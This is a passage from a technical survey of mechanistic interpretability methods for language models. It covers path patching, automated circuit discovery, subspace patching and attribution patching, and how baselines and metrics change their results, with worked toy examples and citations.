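- If the researcher changes A to 0 everywhere, B becomes 0 as well, and the output falls by 3.
- If she changes A only on its direct connection to the output, B stays at 2, and the output falls by 1.
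- If she changes A only on its connection to B, the output still receives A = 1 but B becomes 0, and the output falls by 2.

The effects along the two connections, or edges, add up to the total of 3 because this network, unlike B × M², has no interactions.

We need a third component to distinguish an edge from a longer path. Let C = A + B, and let the output be A + B + C, which is 6 on the clean prompt.

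| Where A changes from 1 to 0 | B | C | Output | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For every receiver | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| For the output only | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| For B only | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| For C only | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Along A → B → C → output only | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

When only B receives the new value of A, B passes the change on to both C and the output. In the last row, C receives 0 from B, while the output still receives 2 from B. Of the seven choices in the first section, the table covers nodes, edges and branches.

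A transformer has no separate wire between two components. But because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can work out what a single receiver would get if one sender had a different output:

input to the receiver = stream − a + a′,

where a is the sender's normal output and a′ is its replacement. All the other components get the unaltered stream. An attention head uses its input in three ways. It forms queries and keys, which together set the attention weights, and values, which the head mixes in those proportions. Many papers count these as three receivers.

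### One sender and one receiver

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their study of the John and Mary sentences to separate a head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through other heads. They describe the procedure as follows, where the new prompt is a version of the sentence with three unrelated names.

1. Run the model on both prompts and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender head set to its value from the new prompt. Freeze every other head at its value from the original prompt, but let MLP blocks and layer norms (steps that rescale a vector before a component reads it) recompute.
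3. During this run, save the value that the receiver would compute from its altered input. The receiver may be a head's query, key or value input, or the final state of the residual stream.
4. Run the original prompt once more, write the saved value into the receiver, and let everything after it compute as usual.
5. Compare the logit difference with the normal one, and average over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

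In the journal version of their theory, Geiger and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention, because the value that goes into the last run comes from a run that already contained a replacement. In do-notation, with x as the original prompt, h as the sender, R as the receiver and F as the frozen components,

r* = R(x | do(h = h′, F = F(x)))

patched output = Y(x | do(R = r*)).

Geiger and colleagues add that simpler versions freeze nothing. The choice of F can change the result a lot. Let A be the sender and C the receiver in the toy network. If B is an attention head, the researcher freezes it at 2, so C becomes 0 + 2 = 2 and the output falls by 1. If B is an MLP block, it recomputes to 0, so C becomes 0 and the output falls by 3. Wang and colleagues would say both cases patch the direct path from A to C, since they count routes through MLP blocks as direct.

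They treated the task as moving information between tokens, which is what attention heads do. Their tests only partly support leaving MLP blocks out. The model still did the task well when they knocked out any single block after the first layer, but it failed when they knocked out all of those blocks together.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. When the receiver was the final residual stream, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect, including the name movers L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0. When the receivers were the name movers' queries, four earlier heads had a large effect: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. The noising sweep had left open how L8H6 affects the answer, and these results show that it does so largely by changing where the name movers attend.

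The same paper also uses "activation patching" for a different experiment. To find out what the four S-inhibition heads transmit, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs for every receiver, using outputs from prompts that changed one kind of information at a time. They froze nothing, because later name movers depend on earlier ones and freezing would have hidden that dependence. The logit difference fell from its normal 3.55 to 1.77 when the heads carried the wrong name to avoid, and to −0.99 when they carried the wrong position to avoid. So the heads' signal is mostly about where the repeated name first appears.

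### Is it a path or an edge?

In an appendix that translates other groups' terms, Miller and colleagues equate Wang and colleagues' path patching with "edge resample ablation". The word "edge" fits because the procedure tests one sender and one receiver at a time, and "resample" fits because the replacement value comes from another prompt. But a table in Miller and colleagues' paper lists the method as "path".

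The translation holds only if attention heads are the only nodes in the graph. Miller and colleagues normally treat MLP blocks as nodes too, and in such a graph the fall of 3 in the toy network would come from both the edge from A to C and the chain from A through B to C. Someone reproducing a "path patching" result with an edge-patching library could therefore get a fall of 1 instead of the original 3.

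*Unboxing the Black Box* defines path patching as an intervention on one path that leaves the rest of the network unchanged. This definition describes a complete path from input to output, whereas Wang and colleagues' procedure fixes the path only as far as the receiver and allows everything downstream to change.

### Arbitrary sets of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised path patching to any number of complete paths in any network. To keep the paths apart, they copy every component that has more than one receiver, so that each receiver gets its own copy. They call this operation Treeify. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total:

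G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x occurs four times, once for each path, because a path can go through or around each layer. Numbering the occurrences gives

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Suppose a researcher believes that both layers matter but that f₁ doesn't use the output of f₀. She replaces x₃ with a different input and keeps the original input for the other three. If she is right, the output should hardly change.

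Wang and colleagues corrupt one path and take a large drop as a sign that it matters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues corrupt all the paths that a hypothesis calls unimportant, and take a small change as support for the hypothesis. The result "path patching had little effect" is therefore evidence that the chosen path is unimportant in the first study, but evidence for the proposed explanation in the second.

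The number of paths doubles with every block. GPT-2 small has 12 attention blocks and 12 MLP blocks, so it has 2²⁴ (almost 17 million) paths, even without splitting the attention blocks into heads. Reusing one alternative input on all unimportant paths reduces the computation, because the software can then compute each shared term once. Miller and colleagues still consider the approach often impractical and left it out of their experiments.

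Some claims can be stated in terms of paths but not in terms of sets of heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks, in which two induction heads continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head finds the earlier "N" and copies what followed it. In the usual explanation, the head's query and value inputs depend directly on the tokens, while its key input depends on an earlier head that looks one token back.

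The researchers scored explanations on a scale where 100% means the loss stays the same on every example, and 0% means the explanation does no better than ignoring the induction heads. The usual explanation scored 28.2%. They then added routes through other first-layer heads, routes for matching sequences of up to three tokens, and routes for a general tendency to repeat earlier words, which raised the score to 73.5%. Every version included the same two induction heads, so a method that only includes or excludes whole heads could not have distinguished the versions.

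Path patching also includes some older methods as special cases. Patching all the paths through one head is the same as replacing that head's output, though Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still call it path patching. They count causal tracing as another special case, but in their comparison on GPT-2 small, they use "causal tracing" to mean writing one head's noised value into a clean run. Meng and colleagues did the reverse, writing clean values into a noised run.

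The comparison used prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Noise in the input to head L5H6 lowered this to 82.5%, while replacing the head's value with its value from a prompt containing a different number left it at 88.0%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that the head helps recognise that the prompt contains a number, which is true of both prompts.

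### Testing every edge automatically

ACDC, the search algorithm from the first section, automates the one-edge experiment. A researcher chooses a threshold τ, and the algorithm works from the output towards the input (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*).

1. Start with the whole network as the circuit, and visit the output node first.
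2. For each edge into the current node, temporarily replace what the edge carries with the sender's activation on a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the circuit's predictions now lie from the full model's, using KL divergence.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Move to the next node, and repeat until no nodes remain.

On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

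Once ACDC removes an edge, that edge keeps carrying its corrupted value in all later tests. ACDC therefore tests each edge in a partly corrupted network, whereas Wang and colleagues tested each sender in an otherwise normal one. In the OR circuit from the previous section, C needs only one of A and B. ACDC would remove whichever edge it tested first, because the other is enough, and would then keep the second. Conmy and colleagues report one case where the order of testing affected their results.

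Conmy and colleagues call the replacement itself "activation patching", whether it is applied to a node or an edge. They therefore call the experiment with one sender and one receiver activation patching, while Wang and colleagues call it path patching and Miller and colleagues call it edge resample ablation.

### Attention knockout

Mor Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout in a 2023 study of how language models recall facts. They block attention from one token position to another, for instance from the last token of the prompt to the subject, in all heads across a window of neighbouring layers at once. If the prediction gets worse, it depended on information passing from the subject to the last token at those layers.

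The blocked connection between positions is a set of edges from the residual stream at the subject to the heads that carry information from it to the last token, although the method's name contains neither "edge" nor "path". Other positions can still attend to the subject, which they could not usefully do if the researcher had overwritten the subject's activation.

Geva and colleagues block a connection by setting its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives it a weight of zero. They don't take a replacement from a second prompt. The softmax makes the remaining weights add up to one, so this differs from replacing hidden vectors with zeros, although Geiger and colleagues cite the study as an example of that. If a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three positions, blocking the first doubles the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Replacing the first position's contribution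 with zeros would leave them at 0.3 and 0.2.

The procedure also differs from the "knockout" in Wang and colleagues' circuit tests, where the term means replacing a head's output with a mean.

### Replacing part of a vector

The experiments so far replace whole activations or the contributions of whole positions. But the information a researcher wants to test may lie along one direction in an activation, spread over many neurons that also carry other information. She can then replace only the activation's component along that direction, in three steps.

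1. Rotate the activations from the base run and the source run into new coordinates, chosen so that the information of interest occupies the first few.
2. Copy those coordinates from the source to the base, and leave the others alone.
3. Rotate the result back, and let the base run continue from it.

As a formula, this is

h* = h<sub>base</sub> + Rᵀ(R h<sub>source</sub> − R h<sub>base</sub>),

where each row of the matrix R is one of the chosen directions. The rows have length one and are at right angles to each other. Geiger and others call the operation a distributed interchange intervention. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda call it subspace activation patching. For a single direction v, both amount to

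h* = h<sub>base</sub> + (v · h<sub>source</sub> − v · h<sub>base</sub>) v.

Suppose an activation has two neurons, with values (3, 1) in the base run and (5, 5) in the source run, and the network stores the information in their sum. The direction is then (1, 1)/√2, and the formula gives

(3, 1) + ½ × (10 − 4) × (1, 1) = (6, 4).

The new vector, (6, 4), has the source's sum, 10, and the base's difference, 2. Swapping only the first neuron would have given (5, 1), which has neither. The neurons did not take the values 6 and 4 in either run, so a subspace patch can put individual neurons into unfamiliar states even though it combines parts of real activations.

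If R includes every direction, the formula returns the full source activation, so the operation is ordinary activation patching. If the rows of R line up with single neurons, the operation replaces the values of those neurons. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues split an activation into its projection onto a subspace and the remainder, and treat the two parts as separate nodes of the network. A researcher can then patch the projection along one chosen path, which combines subspace patching with path patching.

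Researchers choose R in different ways, but the swap that follows is the same. Distributed alignment search, another 2023 method by Geiger and others, adjusts R until swaps change the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* credits it with extending causal abstraction to larger models through gradient-based distributed interchange interventions. A researcher can also take R from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most and doesn't require a proposed algorithm.

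A rotation can isolate only information that the network stores in straight directions. If the network stores some concepts in other ways, Geiger and colleagues expect that researchers will need nonlinear maps. These maps must be invertible so that researchers can convert the altered vector back to the original coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that without limits on the map, almost any network can be made to match any algorithm, so a match is no longer evidence about how the network works.

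### The dispute over learned directions

Even with plain rotations, a search can find a direction that works for the wrong reason, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). A network with three neurons illustrates the problem. On input x, the neurons take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron follows the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

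Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, and patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third neuron. The formula gives

(1, 0, 1) + ½ × (5 − 1) × (1, 1, 0) = (3, 2, 1).

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source input would produce. The difference between the inputs comes from a neuron that has no effect on the output, and the patch turns that difference into activity in a neuron that is normally inactive. Patching the third neuron alone also gives 5, so you can't tell from the output which direction the network uses.

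Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion. They report examples from factual recall and from the John and Mary task, where they targeted the S-inhibition heads' position signal. One check is to remove the part of the direction that later weights map to zero, then patch again. In the toy network, this leaves only the second neuron, which is zero in both runs, so the patch does nothing. Patching the third neuron still has its full effect after the same check.

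Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would find intuitive and want to keep. They attributed the illusions reported in real models to how Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated their directions, but credited the original paper with advancing the field.

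In GPT-2 small, each MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations can't affect the stream. Almost any direction that a search finds there will have a component in those dimensions, which is some reason not to reject a direction merely for having one. Testing how much of the effect remains without that component is more informative. The two groups agree on the formula for the swap but disagree about when a successful swap shows that the network itself uses the direction.

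## Is attribution patching a form of activation patching?

Attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching without replacing any activations. A researcher runs the network normally on both prompts, then uses a gradient to estimate the effect of each replacement.

The names "attribution patching" and "activation patching" are easy to confuse. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) say that activation patching is not attribution patching, but later call their own gradient method "edge activation patching". Neel Nanda named attribution patching in a post that later papers date to either 2022 or 2023.

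### How the estimate works

The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation vector is a list of slopes, one for each entry. Each slope is the rate at which the metric would change if that entry moved slightly and the others stayed the same. Software computes these slopes in a backward pass, which works from the output towards the input.

Let a be the activation in the base run and a′ its value in the source run. Multiplying each slope by the distance that its entry would move, and adding up the results, gives

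Y(x | do(a = a′)) − Y(x) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂Y/∂a.

The left side is the effect of actually replacing the activation. The right side is the first-order term of the Taylor series for that effect, so it leaves out terms in the square and higher powers of the change. The two sides are equal if the metric depends linearly on the activation.

Attribution patching takes one forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass on the base prompt. Together these estimate the effect of patching every component at once, while activation patching takes a separate forward pass for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion places to patch on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron at each token.

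In the toy network Y = B × M², the slope with respect to M is 2 × B × M.

| Base run | Slope | Change in M | Estimated effect | Effect of a real replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (B = 2, M = 3) | 12 | −2 | −24 | −16 |
| Corrupted (B = 1, M = 1) | 2 | +2 | +4 | +8 |

The first estimate would leave the output at 18 − 24 = −6, but B × M² can't be negative when B is positive. The real effects in the two directions differ by a factor of two, but the estimates differ by a factor of six. Papers differ in where they take the gradient. Syed and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues compute it on the clean run, whereas *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the standard method as starting from the corrupted activation.

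Some metrics make the estimate useless. KL divergence from the model's normal output is zero in the clean run and can't go lower, so its slope there is zero and every component gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues therefore avoided it. The toy network has the same problem if the metric is (Y − 18)². The estimate from the clean run is 0, but actually replacing M gives (2 − 18)² = 256.

### Related names

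Kramár and colleagues shorten attribution patching to AtP and call their corrected version AtP*. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the formula to edges, multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. Syed and colleagues' EAP also includes sorting the edges by the size of their scores and keeping the top ones as the circuit. Syed and colleagues present EAP as a new method, but Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov credit it to Nanda in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024).

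Samuel Marks and colleagues used gradient estimates, which they call estimated indirect effects, in their 2024 work on sparse feature circuits. The nodes of these circuits are features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also describes EAP as a linear approximation of the indirect effect. An "indirect effect" in a paper on circuits may therefore be an estimate, whereas Vig and colleagues measured theirs by running the model with the mediator replaced.

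The formula is older than the name "attribution patching". Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had already used similar formulas to prune networks, and they cite a 2019 paper by Paul Michel and others on attention heads. Michel's head importance score is the absolute value of a · ∂L/∂a, where a is the head's output and L is the model's loss. Setting a′ to zero in the attribution patching formula gives −a · ∂L/∂a. The score therefore estimates the effect of zeroing a head, which requires no second prompt, whereas attribution patching usually estimates the effect of replacing an activation with one from a second prompt.

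The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion, as it can with real replacements. A head with the same output on both prompts gets an attribution patching score of zero but may have a large importance score. In the toy network, the importance score of M on the clean prompt is 3 × 12 = 36, while real zero ablation of M lowers the output by 18.

### Averaging the gradient between two runs

A gradient taken at one point can be misleading if the gradient changes on the way to the other activation. Integrated gradients, a 2017 method for scoring input features, averages the gradient over several points along the path. Hanna and colleagues combined it with EAP to create EAP-IG. They blend the embeddings of the two prompts in five proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients.

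Blending the inputs changes every activation in the network, including those in the bypass. Marks and colleagues instead blend the two values of the activation being scored and leave the rest of the run clean. This is slower, because the software has to go through the layers one at a time. For the toy network, suppose B and M both change linearly with the input.

| Way of estimating the effect of corrupting M | Estimated fall |
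|---|---|
| Gradient on the clean run | 24 |
| Average of the clean and corrupted gradients | 14 |
| Average over blended inputs, many steps | 12.7 |
| Average over blended values of M, many steps | 16 |

Only the last method gives the true fall of 16. With blended inputs, more steps don't help. Five steps give 14.7, and many steps settle at 12.7, between the noising effect of 16 and the denoising effect of 8. EAP-IG therefore averages over many states of the bypass, and its result need not match the effect of any single replacement.

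This may be part of the reason for a puzzling result in Hanna and colleagues' tests on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching scores, higher than EAP's. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of all edges was closer to the true one. EAP-IG did better among roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for building a circuit.

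The circuits differed more. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits didn't reproduce the model's behaviour at all until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block too low. Averaging the clean and corrupted gradients did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement.

Miller and colleagues' software contains another version, which blends the activations of all components at once. Hanna and colleagues found it in the code, since the accompanying paper doesn't discuss it. This version did worse than EAP-IG on five of the six tasks.

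### How the estimate misses large effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for components with a large true effect and a small estimate, and identified two common causes.

The first is saturated attention. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.99, and the patch would lower that token's attention score by 6. Near 0.99 the softmax is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.01, so the estimated new weight is about 0.93. The actual new weight is about 0.20. The QK fix corrects this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

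The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the metric by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the component looks unimportant. GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates, with a small adjustment for the component's own layer. In a 12-layer network where the whole indirect effect passes through a single later layer, the result would be (10 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 = 1. The component no longer looks unimportant, though the exact match with its true effect is a coincidence.

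Kramár and colleagues support this explanation with three neurons in Pythia-12B. These neurons had large effects, but their estimates were very low until the researchers applied GradDrop. Their direct effects were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons with a direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well. The third has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between indirect routes.

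In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives, including patching components in random groups. AtP* did even better on single prompt pairs. GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

These results concern how the estimates rank components, and Kramár and colleagues write that they present no evidence on how close the estimated effects are to the true ones. They use the estimates to select the highest-ranked components, which a researcher then tests with activation patching. They also expect the estimates to work less well for whole layers, where a replacement changes more at once.

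### How large the errors are

Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching estimates with activation patching scores on a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained 27% of the variation in the activation patching scores (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which they concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But with a relationship this weak, the conclusion depends on which score is on which axis. For ordinary least-squares lines, the two possible slopes multiply to R², so swapping the axes would give a slope of 0.27 / 0.531 ≈ 0.51. By the same reasoning, the estimates would then be about half the true effects.

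EAP nevertheless did better than ACDC on two of three tasks at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. But recovering the right components doesn't guarantee a working circuit. For the John and Mary sentences, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-found components, and its faithfulness was 0%.

Zhang and Wang measured errors on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. It runs from 7.4% to 68.7%. (The lowest figure is for Gemma-2-2B on the greater-than task, which the paper also describes as incompatible with Gemma's tokenizer. The next lowest is 14.8%.)

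They trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network and correct it by adding the next term of the Taylor series, which is half the curvature times the square of the change. For the toy network, the curvature with respect to M is 2 × B = 4 on the clean run, so the extra term is ½ × 4 × 2² = 8. The corrected estimate is −24 + 8 = −16, which is exact because the formula contains no power of M above the square. A second version divides the change into five steps and corrects each one.

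| Model and task | Attribution patching | With correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary sentences | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary sentences | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary sentences | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

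The correction works well on most name tasks but hardly at all on factual recall. On Pythia-410M's factual prompts, integrated gradients along the path of the patch left an error of 63.9%, almost the same as the five-step correction. With enough steps, both methods should converge on the true effect. Here they agree with each other but not with activation patching, which suggests that smooth curvature doesn't fully explain the error on these prompts.

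The correction also takes more computation than patching. By Zhang and Wang's count, it needs two backward passes per head, while actually patching one head takes a single forward pass. For a short list of doubtful heads, patching seems both exact and less computationally demanding. Luyang Zhang, Minxing Zheng and Jialu Wang take this approach in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026). They found that a few components account for most of the error, and that each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. Their method actually patches a few components and uses the measured errors to adjust the estimates for the others, so the final scores include both exact effects and adjusted estimates.

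Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, compare methods by how well they locate the components and connections that matter for a task. Attribution methods did best, along with methods that learn which parts of the network to switch off. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the two best attribution methods were EAP with activations from a counterfactual prompt and EAP-IG with blended inputs. These results are good evidence that gradient estimates help to find circuits, but they don't show that any individual score is accurate. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, a method designed to find faithful circuits, and its scores for single heads were less accurate than those from plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

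### When a paper calls an estimate "patching"

Surveys often group attribution patching with activation patching. *Unboxing the Black Box* lists attribution patching next to path patching, but explains that attribution patching uses a gradient. Cirillo and colleagues include attribution patching under "causal intervention", which they define as techniques that modify activations, but they also call the method an approximation.

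A paper may use both methods for different claims. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, studied how language models choose between "able" and "unable" in sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam". They replaced activations to find the layers at which the answer flips between the two words, and used attribution patching to find the important connections between components. Their finding about layers therefore comes from running the model with altered activations, while their finding about connections is based on estimates. Bhattacharyya and Wein state this clearly, but a reader who sees only "patching results" in a summary could give both findings the same weight.

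The notation can add to the confusion, because papers usually introduce the estimate as the right side of an equation that has do(a = a′) on the left, and then report the estimate. A backward pass, gradient or Taylor expansion in the methods section is a more reliable sign of what the researchers computed than the do() notation.

Some conclusions require actually replacing the activations. An estimate can't show that a patch changes the model's answer, because the patched model was never run. It also can't show that the effects of several heads in a layer add up, because the formula is linear, so the heads' estimates always sum to the estimate for all of them together, even when their real effects don't. For the same reason, the INT term from noising and denoising would be zero for any two heads in the same layer if a researcher computed it from estimates on one base run.

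Attribution patching and activation patching scores can also differ because they are averaged over prompts differently. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true importance as the absolute value of its average effect over prompts, but their estimate averages the absolute values of the estimated effects. If a component raises the metric by 5 on one prompt and lowers it by 5 on another, its importance is 0 by the definition and 5 by the estimate, even if the gradient gives the exact effect on both prompts.

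Checking the top-ranked components with activation patching identifies those that attribution patching overestimated, but not those it underestimated and ranked too low to be checked. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found that head L4H11, which helps detect repeated names, has the seventh-largest true effect on the John and Mary task. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 heads would have missed it.

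## How much do results change when the name stays the same but the baseline or metric changes?

Even when a researcher actually replaces an activation, the same runs can give different scores. In the toy network Y = B × M², the corrupted output is 1 and the clean output is 18. Denoising M raises the output from 1 to 9. The result is a rise of 8, a proportional change of 9/1 − 1 = 8, or a recovery of (9 − 1) / (18 − 1) = 47%, depending on the metric. The rise and the proportional change match only because the corrupted output is 1. Noising M lowers the output from 18 to 2, which is a fall of 16, a proportional change of −89%, or 94% of the total effect.

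### The usual metrics

Let r be the right answer, such as "Paris", and r′ a wrong one, such as "Rome". Most papers use one of five metrics, given here for denoising.

- Probability: P(r). The effect of a patch is P<sub>patched</sub>(r) − P<sub>corrupted</sub>(r).
- Logit difference: LD = logit(r) − logit(r′).
- Normalised recovery: (LD<sub>patched</sub> − LD<sub>corrupted</sub>) / (LD<sub>clean</sub> − LD<sub>corrupted</sub>). This is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result.
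- KL divergence: D = Σ P<sub>clean</sub>(t) log(P<sub>clean</sub>(t) / P(t)), summed over every token t in the vocabulary. The effect is the amount by which the patch reduces D.
- Top-answer accuracy: the share of prompts on which r has the highest logit.

How much the probability changes depends on the starting logit difference. If only two answers are possible, adding 2 to the logit difference raises P(r) from 50% to 88% when the difference was 0, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% when it was 4. Probability can also change when the model's preference between r and r′ does not. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with logits of 1 for "Paris", 3 for "Rome" and 3 for "the", and a patch adds 2 to the logits of both cities. The probability of "Paris" rises from 6% to 11%, but the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" stays at −2.

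KL divergence covers the whole distribution, so it is also affected by changes to tokens other than r and r′. Accuracy does not change if the top answer stays the same. A patch could move the logit difference from −5 to −0.1 on every prompt without raising accuracy above zero.

Normalised recovery becomes unreliable when the two prompts give nearly the same logit difference. If those two values differ by only 0.05, a patch that shifts the logit difference by 0.03 scores 60%. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* includes a check that leaves out runs where the values differ by less than 0.1 logits.

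For circuits, there are two common ways to calculate faithfulness:

plain share = circuit / full model

normalised share = (circuit − everything replaced) / (full model − everything replaced).

Miller and colleagues use the plain share of the logit difference, following Wang and colleagues. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses the normalised share and also measures completeness, which is whether replacing the circuit does as much damage as replacing the whole network. Suppose someone claims that M alone is the circuit in the toy network and tests this on the clean prompt by replacing B.

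| Replacement value | Output with B replaced | Output with B and M replaced | Plain share | Normalised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Mean of the two prompts | 13.5 | 6 | 75% | 62.5% |
| Value from the corrupted prompt | 9 | 1 | 50% | 47% |

The same circuit's score ranges from 0% to 75%. With mean values, even an empty circuit would have a plain share of 6/18 = 33%, but its normalised share is always zero.

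### Noise against a similar word

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* describes the first systematic tests of these choices. Zhang and Nanda put clean activations into corrupted runs on five tasks, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. They compared two ways of corrupting the input, adding Gaussian noise to the key words and replacing those words with similar ones, and they also compared several metrics.

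The factual recall experiment in GPT-2 XL used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time at the subject's last token. Corrupting the subject with noise produced a clear peak in the effect around layer 16, while replacing the subject produced a peak that was hardly visible. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. But for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Results from one method therefore can't be converted to the other by a fixed factor.

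"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" tested GPT-2 small on sentences about John and Mary, corrupting the second "John" either by adding noise or by changing it to "Mary". It counted an attention head as detected if patching that head had an effect more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

| Corruption | Metric | Heads that appear to help | Heads that appear to hurt |
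|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced name | Logit difference | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Replaced name | Probability | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7 |
| Replaced name | KL divergence | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | L3H0, L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Noise | Probability | L3H0, L5H5, L7H9, L8H6 | L0H10, L10H7, L11H10 |
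| Noise | KL divergence | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6 | L0H10, L10H7, L11H10 |

The attention head L0H10 looks harmful under noise, although Wang and colleagues found that it helps. On clean prompts, it attends from the second "John" to the first and signals that the name is repeated. Zhang and Nanda found that the noise largely destroys this attention pattern.

The name movers also attend differently under the two corruptions. On clean prompts, their average attention weight on "Mary" was 0.58. Replacing the name preserved this pattern with the names' roles reversed, while adding noise split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered 104% of the logit difference after name replacement and 49% after noise. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism under study as well as removing information it uses.

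The probability metric did not detect L11H10 because the probability was already near zero. After the replacement, the model gave the right name a probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. Detection required a drop of 2.7 points, and patching L11H10 lowered the probability by 2.2. With three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.05%, and the probability metric detected neither harmful head, while the logit difference could still detect both.

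All six rows of the table omit the name movers L9H6 and L10H0. When the researchers instead corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" and left the second "John" alone, they found all three name movers with most combinations of corruption method and metric, but no longer found the S-inhibition heads with any. Zhang and Nanda suggest that corrupting different words lets patching trace different information, and recommend trying several choices of words.

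### Probability against logit difference

The metric also affects the evidence for Meng and colleagues' hypothesis that models recall facts at the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of MLP patches over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
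| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the baseline and logit difference as the metric, the last subject token has less effect than the middle subject tokens. The peak at the last subject token also depends on restoring several layers at once, since restoring single layers produced only a weak peak.

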